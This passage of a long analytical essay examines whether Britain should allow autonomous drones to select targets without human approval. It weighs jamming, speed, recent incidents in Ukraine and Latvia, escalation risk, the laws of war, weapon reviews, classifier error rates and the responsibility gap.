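The use of fully autonomous drones also seems to be recent. According to Meduza, both armies had until now used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the fully autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. A former Ukrainian defense minister has said that Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and found no weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike by itself. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the July drones, such a weapon now exists.

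Very little is publicly known about China's use of such weapons. Euromaidan Press reports that China and the United States are spending billions on them but that neither is testing them under live fire. Anyone who cites China in support of this argument is therefore relying on evidence of spending, because there is no known case of China using these weapons in combat.

#### The lecture of December 2025

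The Financial Times also quoted a senior British military official who had told a London audience in December 2025 that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". The claim went further than the public evidence at the time. Kokhanovskyy's story was not yet public, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia came seven months later. The official may have had secret intelligence, or may have meant drones flown by human pilots, who hunt soldiers every day.

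The speaker may have been Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, who gave the annual lecture at RUSI on 15 December. But the phrase is not in the government's text of the lecture, so either he added it while speaking or someone else said it. In that text, *Chief of the Defence Staff speech* (2025), Knighton called for Britain to win "the race to exploit new technology". His predecessor, Sir Tony Radakin, had also talked about winning a race, according to Shephard Media's *Nuclear “Manhattan Project-type endeavour” plausible for AI advancement*, but worried that people were concentrating on the technology and neglecting strategy. A country can win a race to adopt AI without letting weapons choose their own targets.

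#### Might adversaries prefer to keep people in control?

Armies have practical reasons to keep a person involved, even if they have no ethical objection to autonomous targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded from the "Terminator" test that keeping humans in the loop must have proved more effective. The test was apparently never repeated, which fits that conclusion, but Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans would explain this equally well. Officials were also discussing a looser rule with defense companies, which would be odd if the test had gone badly.

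The forecast about adversaries is probably right, at least for Russia. The evidence is only of small-scale experiments, but that is enough to support a forecast.

### Jamming and the link to the operator

Drones clearly matter in this war. RUSI's *Episode 128*, a podcast with the retired American general David Petraeus, attributes nearly 90% of Russian front-line casualties to unmanned systems. However, if armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target, people picked the targets in nearly all of those attacks. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the value of removing the person.

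Jamming is the best reason to think that removing the person helps. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands in return. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and disrupts the link when the noise is stronger than the real signal at the receiver. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 meters from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal at the drone is about 400 times stronger.

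Armies tend to put jammers near the things they most want to protect, so the link often fails towards the end of the flight, when a person would be deciding whether to strike. Trees and hills can also block the signal as the drone dives. Onboard software avoids this problem because the camera and the computer are both on the drone. Drones in a group can also pass information to one another over short distances, which makes them harder to jam. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that one Ukrainian company's swarm software has been used in more than 10,000 missions, though none involved a fully autonomous swarm of hundreds of drones that reacts in real time.

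It is much harder to say how much all this would help in a war. Hauschild, in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, reports Petraeus's view that swarms could decide the outcome. Knighton was more cautious, telling an arms fair in September 2025 that new technology had not yet broken the deadlock in Ukraine (Army Technology, 2025). That is a reason to doubt that the next step in autonomy will be decisive when the previous ones were not. It doesn't prove the advantage is small, because two armies with the same new weapon may offset each other's advantage, and an army without it might lose.

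Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) stressed that AI drones need new algorithms, a lot of computing power and long testing. The computing power, at least, is now cheap. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia does not sell the July drone's minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets. Testing still takes time, but an army that doesn't mind hitting the wrong things can skip much of it, which may be the most realistic sense in which adversaries "won't care".

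### Where speed matters

The argument about speed is separate and applies mostly to defense. In the ministry's example, a ship's radar detects a hypersonic missile 30 kilometers away, and the crew has less than 18 seconds to identify it, decide what to do and shoot it down.

A small drone is much slower. At 150 kilometers an hour, it takes four minutes to cover 10 kilometers, which is long enough for a person to look at it properly. But if forty arrive together, one officer who has to approve each shot has six seconds per drone. She could instead approve fire against the whole group, or let the guns fire automatically while she watches for a friendly aircraft. She can often stay "on the loop", supervising the guns, even when she has no time to approve each shot. Jamming need not cut her off, because a cable can connect her console to the guns.

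The need for this kind of speed is less obvious for attacking forces. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that Maven could let small army teams make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", which for one person would be one every 3.6 seconds. Few armies have enough weapons to act on that many. Ukraine's claim of up to 2,000 successful strikes a day comes to about 83 an hour, so twenty officers on duty could spend more than 14 minutes on each. If every success took three attempts, they would still have nearly five minutes per attempt.

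Some targets must be hit within five minutes, such as a launcher that has just fired and is about to drive away. But approving the strike might take 20 seconds, while finding the launcher and getting a weapon to it takes much longer. An army would usually save more time by speeding up those steps.

### Would a choice made before the link fails be enough?

The argument is weakest on jamming. A person can pick the target while the link to the drone still works and leave the rest to onboard guidance. Supporters tend to overlook this option and compare a drone that does everything itself with one that is useless once jammed.

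The only hit rates that seem to be public don't separate these arrangements. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that AI raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50% to around 80%. At those rates, an army would need about 1.25 drones per hit instead of between two and just over three. Most of this gain probably came from better steering, because armies at that time mainly used machine vision to follow targets that operators had chosen.

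A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 50 of them. Pilots have already picked targets for 40 of those drones, and the other 10 have no target. Assume a drone hits 80% of the time if it has a target and can steer all the way to it.

| Arrangement | Drones that can finish an attack | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers all the way | 50 | 40 |
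| Pilot picks the target, software steers if the link fails | 90 | 72 |
| Software may also pick a target if the link fails | 100 | 80 |

Onboard guidance adds 40 hits, 32 of which don't require software to choose a target. The other eight do, and they depend on the software recognizing a launcher as reliably as the pilot would. A strike on a farm truck mistaken for a launcher would still count as a hit.

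Suppose instead that the link usually fails early, and pilots had picked a target in only 10 of the 50 jammed cases. Guidance towards a chosen target would then add 8 hits, and software selection would add 32. The case for letting software select therefore depends heavily on how often links fail before anyone has picked a target. The ministry could measure this in exercises, which would give it a much better basis for the decision than a general claim about adversaries.

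Other technology can also keep a person involved for longer. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Planners can choose a fixed target, such as a bridge or a headquarters, before launch. The difficult cases are mobile targets beyond reliable communications, such as the rocket launchers in the running example once jamming covers the whole strip. In those cases, closer human control probably does mean that fewer attacks succeed.

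### The drones that hit a Latvian oil depot

Jamming can also make it more dangerous to let a weapon operate on its own. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometers from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but the Latvian defense minister had to resign, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026).

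Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia. The usual method is spoofing, or sending false satellite-navigation signals so that a drone miscalculates its position. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was discussing another theory, in which the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and autonomously locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming.

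The main evidence for the lock-on theory comes from Modris Kairišs, who runs the Latvian forces' center for unmanned systems. He noted that both drones had hit the same point, which suggested an element of AI in their programming, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). A digest from the EPP Group, a bloc in the European Parliament, records that he had raised the idea soon after the crash but warned that it was too early to be sure of the drones' type or origin.

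This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two drones with the same programmed destination and the same false position could also end up in the same place. Electronic warfare regularly sends drones astray without any need for AI to explain it. Höller mentions Ukrainian drones that crashed in the Baltic states in March, one of them into a power plant chimney. Another came in from Belarus in August, "most likely under the influence of russian electronic warfare", according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026). If spoofing were the only cause, it would be a bigger coincidence that drones possibly meant for one oil facility landed on another. The two explanations are also compatible, since spoofing could have brought the drones to the wrong country and image recognition could then have guided them to oil tanks there.

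If that is what happened, the software correctly recognized an oil tank and still attacked an ally. The limit on the type of target worked, but the limit on the area failed because the drones could not determine their location. So the jamming that makes it useful to remove the human can also disable one of the limits that British policy accepts in the human's place. Designers can reduce this risk, for example by making the drone compare the ground below with stored images and abort the attack if they don't match. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently used such images to stay on course, although one still hit a wall.

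Remotely controlled weapons go astray too. In June 2026 a sea drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța. According to the Ukrainian account reported in *Sea Drone Explodes In Romania’s Constanța Port* (Orlova, 2026), Russian jamming had cut Ukraine's control of it. Romania had not yet confirmed whose drone it was. A human operator offers no protection if the link is lost and nobody has decided what the weapon should do next. But a weapon that stops or sinks itself when it loses contact is much less dangerous to bystanders than one that searches for a target.

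In its 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence warned that a more autonomous weapon is not necessarily more capable. A British commander would have to weigh the extra hits that autonomy provides against attacks on the wrong targets and the trouble those attacks cause with allies.

### Escalation and imitation

A weapon that is useful in battle may still make a war more likely or harder to stop. In Small Wars Journal, Mako warns of a battlefield "flash crash". The term comes from finance, where in 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

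A military version might begin during a tense standoff, when a British drone mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher and attacks it. Russian air defenses automatically fire at the nearest aircraft. British software classifies this as the start of an attack and releases more drones. Ministers find out about the original mistake after three rounds of shooting.

No known war has started like this, and automatic ship defenses have existed for decades without causing one. But those defenses only shoot at things flying towards the ship, which keeps the fighting local, whereas a drone that searches another country's territory can hit something important far away. The risk is therefore much greater for weapons that search for targets, and greater in a crisis than in the middle of a war. A government worried about this risk could allow unsupervised attacks only once major fighting had begun.

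Mako also thinks the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal will change what everyone else expects. Other governments would feel pressure to copy it, including some that would rather keep people involved. Russian officials can cite British weapons just as Carns can cite Russian ones, and both sides could end up with weapons that neither would have chosen alone.

This argument is less persuasive about Russia, which was apparently testing such drones before Carns spoke in Riga. British restraint would probably not stop it. The argument is more persuasive about countries that have not yet decided, and about Britain's own officers. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Mako describes how commanders could come to see this as a practical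 necessity before anyone senior has approved it.

### Does Britain have to decide before a war?

Ukraine's experience suggests that Britain could wait. According to RUSI, software there changes weekly and hardware every few weeks, so engineers might be able to add target selection to an existing drone after a war begins.

An army could probably add the code during a war, but that would be a bad time to test it. Testing a classifier means collecting pictures of the right vehicles in the right places, adding lookalikes and decoys, and measuring how often the software makes mistakes. Operators also need to practice setting limits. An army that rushed this work under fire would be likely to kill more civilians and more of its own soldiers.

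Britain has already started preparing. On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a data agreement with Ukraine that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They want mandatory testing alongside the investment and warn that Britain could otherwise become less secure.

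There is a good case for building and testing early, but this doesn't mean ministers should authorize use early and in general terms. They could approve the unsupervised mode for incoming missiles now, keep it locked for attacks on vehicles until jamming reaches an agreed level, and rule it out in towns. Mako proposes something similar for the United States, a memorandum specifying when humans can and cannot be taken out of the loop. Deciding in advance is also more cautious if officers would otherwise improvise.

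#### The debate within NATO

Britain would probably fight alongside allies, so their decisions matter too. The Financial Times described a growing debate inside NATO about whether Western forces must relax their ethical constraints to compete, and Semafor reported that other member countries were considering doing so. Neither named the countries, so it is hard to tell whether this is a serious argument between governments or just a topic at conferences.

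Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief and now its ambassador in London, expects "autonomous and semi-autonomous robotic systems" to fight future wars, according to Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’* (2026). Ukraine isn't a NATO member, but its experience strongly influences those who want to move faster. Semafor wrote that the United States is pushing to deploy fully autonomous weapons, though a senior special operations officer urged caution so that AI uses force only against the targets its users intend.

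After Rēzekne, Western officials had a concrete reason to worry about autonomy, but the countries closest to Russia had a reason to want more of it in air defense. Höller reports that Latvia and Lithuania asked NATO for stronger air defenses. Firing without approval for each shot is easier to justify for guns and interceptors that shoot down drones than for most other weapons. Latvia could consistently want those weapons and object to an ally's drones choosing oil tanks as targets on their own.

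Mako argues that keeping human control over lethal force also makes it easier for allies to work together. A Latvian officer who shares airspace with British drones needs to know what they might attack after losing contact. If Britain and Latvia haven't agreed on that, extra checks or airspace closures around the drones could cancel out any speed they gain.

### How much the argument supports

Russia's ethics matter less to the argument than Carns's remark suggests. If Russia jammed every British radio, Britain would have the same reason to want drones that could carry on alone, whether or not humans chose Russia's targets. Without jamming, British operators could go on choosing targets even if Russia used autonomous weapons everywhere. What adversaries are willing to do does affect how many drones and missiles British defenses must stop at once. Otherwise, the argument depends mostly on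 jamming and distance, which are practical problems that engineers can measure. "They won't care" is not a legal argument either, because an enemy's violations do not excuse one's own.

The argument supports two abilities well: finishing an attack on a target that a person picked before the link failed, and firing at incoming missiles and drones without approval for each shot. It gives some support to a third, searching for military vehicles beyond the reach of a radio link, where there are few civilians and the drone's position can be checked without satellites. The 2022 standard can accommodate all three.

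None of this evidence shows that an army gains much by letting software pick out individual people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had "hunted down" retreating fighters the year before. In the "Terminator" test, an attack with ten drones reportedly killed two soldiers. Neither account compares these attacks with ones where a person chose the targets. An official who wants British weapons to do the same would need to show what an army loses by having a person choose such targets, and how often the software would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

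## Whether the laws of war require a human to choose

Most of the law that would apply to such a weapon is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions and that Britain ratified in 1998. The treaty does not mention autonomous weapons or explicitly require a person to choose each target. The dispute is over whether its general rules on attacks impose that requirement anyway. Two possible changes are at issue. One would let software select the particular target without anyone approving the strike, and the other would let it do so when the targets are people. In both cases, people would still set limits before launch.

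### What attackers have to do

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A rocket launcher nearly always meets this test, while a farm truck meets it only while soldiers are using it. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, attackers must presume that they are, and a similar presumption covers houses, schools and other places that normally have a civilian use. Attackers may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and unlawful, even if it happens to hit one.

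Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what they could expect beforehand, not on how many people died, and there is no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. Damage to a farmhouse might be acceptable if a launcher beside it is about to fire on a crowded barracks, but excessive if the launcher has broken down.

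The article on precautions in attack places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack.

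Britain attached its own interpretations when it ratified the treaty, and *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces them. Britain takes "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. Commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so.

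The last of these could be a large loophole. Once a drone is out of contact, nobody can stop it in practice, so the duty to cancel seems to disappear just when it would be most useful. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), largely closes this gap by going back to the choice of weapon. It argues that if a commander could feasibly have used a weapon that a person can call off, and this would have reduced civilian harm, the law may require that weapon. This seems right, since an army could otherwise avoid the duty by buying less reliable radios.

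### Why the enemy's breaches don't release Britain

Carns's remark that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop" has little legal weight. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations "shall not release the Parties to the conflict from their legal obligations" towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Civilians are not to blame for their army's war crimes, and if each breach released the other side, the first breach in any war would end the protection for everybody. Ministers accept this. In the Commons exchange of June 2025 that Westminster Brief reproduced, Luke Pollard, asked about competitors' ethics, promised that Britain would keep to its legal obligations even if adversaries used AI "in malign ways".

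There is one British qualification. On ratifying, the government declared that it accepted the rules protecting civilians on the basis that its enemies would "scrupulously observe" them too. That sounds like a general condition, but the rest of the declaration is much narrower. It reserves a right of reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law. Britain could use it only if:

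- the enemy had made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or other protected objects
- the enemy had ignored a formal warning
- the decision came from the highest level of government
- the response was proportionate and ended when the violations did

As Hansard (1998) records, the government told MPs that this reserved Britain's right to threaten reprisals if an enemy attacked British civilians. Some lawyers think Britain was not entitled to make the reservation. Even if it is valid, it doesn't help Carns. An enemy whose autonomous drones hit British tanks has not attacked civilians, and permanently allowing British drones to strike without approval would not be a temporary measure to make an enemy stop such attacks.

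Enemy conduct can still affect a commander's legal duty by changing what is feasible, for example when Russian jamming prevents a sergeant from watching the drone's video.

### Two readings of the same duties

One reading of the law, which might be called the case-by-case reading, requires a person to judge each attack. Its supporters argue that the duties fall on people, and that many of these duties depend on facts that exist only at the moment of the strike, such as who is standing next to the launcher. They add that the duty to cancel an attack would make little sense if nobody had to keep paying attention. An article from Queen Mary University of London broadly takes this view. It argues that distinction and precautions "require human judgement" and that Britain's plans for military AI put that judgement at risk.

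On one reading of the law, a commander can make the necessary judgements before launch by setting suitable limits. The Protocol refers to those who "plan *or* decide", and planners work in advance, as they do for artillery fire. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, told the Lords that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the difficulty is how people operate them.

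Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an "attack". The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but this definition doesn't make clear when an attack begins. Suppose a drone fires three small missiles at three launchers over half an hour. The officer who launched the drone decided on the attack if the whole flight counts as one. But if each shot is a separate attack that begins when the software selects a launcher, no person decided on any of them.

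The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this and proposes a compromise. Under it, each strike on a target the weapon selects is a separate attack, but the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal judgment. Before the drone takes off, the officer therefore has to assess every strike it might make, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", over the whole area and all forty minutes. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee, such as farmers driving home at dusk.

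This accepts the main point of the advance reading, that judgment before launch can be enough. But the test is hard to meet, because the officer's judgment has to cover every strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

#### What the Red Cross wants added

The ICRC also wants a new treaty that would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, and not, for example, a hotel where troops are staying. Users would have to supervise these weapons effectively, keep them away from civilians, and limit the area, duration and number of their strikes.

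The ICRC argues that a rigorous reading of existing law should lead to many of the limits it proposes, but it doesn't claim that the law already contains all of them. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called its proposed prohibitions and restrictions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It objected that the draft text in the UN talks had no ban on targeting people and had lost an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC would not need to ask for these rules if it thought the law already required a human to choose every target.

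#### What Britain accepts

Britain is closer to the advance reading, because its 2022 policy accepts operational parameters as a form of human involvement. It regards existing law as a sound framework that focuses on a weapon's effects rather than its technology. But the government also considers some human involvement legally necessary. A policy passage in its *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2024) states that weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" could not satisfy fundamental principles of the laws of war.

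The Financial Times paraphrased its legal experts as saying that no specific British commitment bans removing humans from targeting decisions. That is right about approving each strike and selecting the particular target. It goes too far about removing human involvement altogether, because the government's own position is that weapons with no human involvement could not be lawful.

Jessica Dorsey was more cautious, warning of pressure on the legal frameworks "governing responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection", not of a breach. Foreseeability is probably the most useful of the three terms here, because a commander who sets limits in advance complies with the law only if she can foresee what the weapon will hit, and each extra kilometer or minute makes that harder.

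British officers have little public guidance on how to make this judgment. Sari and Evans note in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the Ministry of Defence has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but "remarkably little" on the law. A project team can look up which ethical risks to record, but not whether the lawyers would treat three strikes as one attack or as three separate attacks.

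The advance reading fits the text of the Protocol better, provided it includes the ICRC's condition that the commander's judgment must cover every possible strike. Without that condition, a commander could set any limits and still claim to have made a judgment.

### A missile at sea and soldiers in a town

The choice between the readings matters less than it might seem once there is a real target. In July 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a set of scenarios for testing autonomous weapons against the law. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) introduces them. Two simple cases are enough here.

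The easier case is a ship's gun such as Phalanx, firing at missiles in automatic mode. An incoming missile is military by nature, can't surrender, and won't revert to civilian use before it arrives. On open water, there is usually nobody close enough to be hurt. A captain who switches on automatic mode can therefore judge nearly every shot in advance, which satisfies the advance reading. A strict version of the case-by-case reading would require approval of each shot, but there may be too little time for that to be feasible as Britain defines the term. The crew can also watch the gun and cancel its fire. The ICRC lists human-supervised defenses of this kind among the ways that armies already limit autonomous weapons to comply with the law.

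The captain's answer might change in a busy strait. Slow attack drones are easier than missiles to mistake for light aircraft, and debris could fall on a ferry. She may have to narrow the settings or go back to manual fire.

The harder case is a drone that hunts soldiers in a town. "Enemy soldier" is a legal category, and engineers have to turn it into something a camera can detect, such as a human shape with a rifle. The ICRC gives several examples of how this could go wrong:

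- A soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender may look to the software much like one who is about to raise it and fire.
- There is no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as one, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate.
- A wounded soldier may lie still, or wave about in pain.
- A civilian carrying weapons out of an army base may be helping the enemy, and so be a lawful target for as long as that lasts, or may just be a thief.

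On the case-by-case reading, sending this drone out with nobody to look at each target is plainly unlawful. The advance reading leads to almost the same result, because before launch the officer would have to be satisfied that the drone won't attack any of these people at any point in its flight. Her usual limits on area and flight time don't help much, since wounded soldiers are found where the fighting is and a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds.

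The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that using swarms that cannot recognize surrender might amount to a denial of quarter, the war crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC's judgment is about risk and does not rule out that a particular strike could be lawful, perhaps one on a sentry at an isolated post.

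One objection is that artillery can't recognize surrender either, yet shelling an occupied trench can be lawful even if it kills a soldier who was raising his hands. But gunners aim at the trench, whereas the drone picks out an individual soldier and steers into him. The Protocol protects anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as unable to fight. If the drone was filming a soldier as he surrendered, it is hard to argue that nobody could have recognized the surrender.

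A better objection is that software might one day do this job more reliably than a frightened young soldier. The Protocol doesn't rule that out. To rely on this, an army would need tests showing that the software spares surrendering and wounded people at least as often as a soldier watching the same video, including when those people behave in ways the engineers didn't anticipate. Nobody seems to have published such tests. Until somebody does, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon favours a drone with an operator whenever one is available.

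### Why an accuracy figure can't settle it

The launcher-hunting drone falls between these two cases, and it is the case where officials are most likely to rely on test results. Suppose an area contains 30 military and 600 civilian vehicles, and that in the laboratory the software detected 90% of military vehicles and mistook 1% of civilian ones for military. If the army sends enough drones to attack every vehicle the software identifies as military, they will hit 27 military and 6 civilian vehicles on average, so about 18% of the attacks will hit civilian vehicles.

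A week later most of the enemy has left, and only 3 military vehicles remain. The software and the civilian vehicles are the same as before. The drones now hit an average of 2.7 military vehicles and still hit 6 civilian ones, so about 69% of the attacks hit civilian vehicles.

| | 30 military, 600 civilian | 3 military, 600 civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles attacked | 27 | 2.7 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 6 | 6 |
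| Share of attacks that are wrong | 18% | 69% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98.6% | 99.0% |

A manufacturer might advertise the figure in the last row. It rises slightly as the weapon becomes far more dangerous to civilians, because the software identifies most civilian vehicles correctly and they now make up nearly everything its sensors detect.

With M military and C civilian vehicles, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian is Cf / (Md + Cf). Engineers can measure d and f in the laboratory, at least for vehicles and weather like those in the test pictures, but M and C depend on the place and the day. To bring the civilian share back to 18% with only 3 military vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

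The law sets no maximum for the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. At 69%, an officer who knows the figures could hardly claim to be directing the attack at a military objective, because whatever the drone attacks is more likely to be civilian than military. The 18% case is more arguable. The ICRC would regard the attack as indiscriminate, because it applies that label whenever civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. A defender would reply that pilots also misidentify vehicles and that the law requires only feasible care.

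The defender is right about perfection, but that makes the comparison with a human reviewer more important. If a sergeant looking at the drone's video would reject five of the six civilian trucks, and the link works and there is enough time, letting her look is a feasible precaution. If jamming has cut the link, the officer has to call off the attack or find another way to reduce the number of civilian trucks hit, such as confining the drones to a road that the enemy has closed to civilians.

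Even a perfect classifier would leave many legal questions about an attack unresolved. It could correctly identify a type of truck without showing that soldiers had borrowed it in the morning and returned it to its owner by noon. It could also correctly identify a launcher next to an ambulance, but its score for "launcher" would contain no information about whether an attack would be proportionate.

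### How Britain reviews a new weapon

Before a commander faces any of these decisions, government lawyers have to approve the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty doesn't prescribe a method, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting ‘weapon reviews’* (2016) points out. In Britain, serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine center in Shrivenham generally carry out the reviews. According to the UK Government, they do so at three points:

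1. when the ministry commits money to developing a capability
2. when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon
3. when the finished weapon enters service

Britain does its own legal review of a weapon even if an ally already uses it and has reviewed it. For urgent purchases, lawyers must still give their advice before the weapon enters service, but they can do so orally and write it up more fully later.

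Ministers rely heavily on this process. When a member of the Lords asked in 2022 which weapons would be acceptable, the defense minister Baroness Goldie pointed to Article 36 reviews (Parallel Parliament). But a review assesses a weapon in its normal or expected use. The lawyers in Shrivenham can establish that the launcher-hunting drone works well enough over open country, but not how many farm trucks will be there on a given afternoon.

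In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) sensibly argues that lawyers conducting a review should both decide whether the weapon is lawful and advise commanders on how they can use AI lawfully. They could, for example, approve the drone only for areas where recent surveillance shows few civilian vehicles, and prohibit its unsupervised mode in towns. Their advice would then supply some of the operational parameters on which British policy depends.

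#### When the software changes

Reviews work best on weapons that stay the same. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* says that with a rifle or a missile "the thing you reviewed was the thing that went to war". The ministry schedules reviews at three points, the last of which is when a weapon enters service, but engineers may retrain a drone's image classifier many times after that.

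Retraining can improve one ability and damage another. Suppose new pictures from Ukraine raise the detection rate in the example from 90% to 95% but also raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. With 30 military and 600 civilian vehicles, the drones would now hit 28.5 military and 12 civilian vehicles on average. An engineer asked to find more launchers would report a success, even though the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles would have risen from 18% to 30%.

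The ICRC holds that states must conduct a new legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. Nearly every retraining of a classifier could have that effect. If software changes weekly, as it does in Ukraine, lawyers would have to complete about 52 reviews a year for one type of drone. They would probably either badly delay the updates or start approving them without much thought, as hurried reviewers of targets do.

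As a workable compromise, lawyers could approve the weapon together with a fixed set of tests, including plenty of civilian lookalikes from the places where the army expects to fight. Engineers could install a software update if it passed these tests. A failed test, a new type of target or a move to a different kind of terrain would require a full review. The engineers would also have to keep the test pictures out of the training data, or the software might pass by memorising the answers.

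This wouldn't work for a weapon that goes on learning after someone activates it, because nobody has tested the version that attacks. The ICRC thinks such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere, if users can't foresee how they will behave. Engineers can avoid the problem by freezing the software before each flight. The ministry doesn't seem to have published any rule on this, or on how large an update must be to require another legal review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a British drone with new software is still essentially the one the lawyers approved.

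## Who is responsible for a strike no person approved

Even if lawyers approve a drone, engineers test it properly and an officer sets sensible limits, it might still kill a family in a farm truck. If no person approved the strike, it is hard to say whom the relatives should blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that they could fairly blame nobody.

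Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has registered the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge here, and his argument goes roughly like this:

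1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control or foresee.
3. The programmers and the manufacturer could not foresee what an autonomous machine would decide.
4. The commander who sent the machine did not control its decision.
5. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so the machine can't answer for the deaths either.
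6. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Philosophers call the result a "responsibility gap".

### How wide is the gap?

Sparrow argues that respect for people, even our enemies, requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His argument is convincing for wrongful deaths, since the laws of war would mean little if prosecutors could never charge anyone, but less so for deaths that involve no wrongdoing. If a shell with a hidden defect lands on a house, there may be no culprit, though the relatives still deserve an explanation and probably compensation.

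Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. The manufacturer may have told the army about the weapon's weaknesses, in which case the army took the risk. And a machine that learns from experience may do things its makers never predicted, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. But he accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, and many realistic failures would involve negligence. An engineer who trained the launcher-hunting drone only on summer pictures, or a manager who hid bad test results, has done something wrong that an inquiry could identify. Someone can be at fault even if dozens of people worked on the software and it is difficult to find out who.

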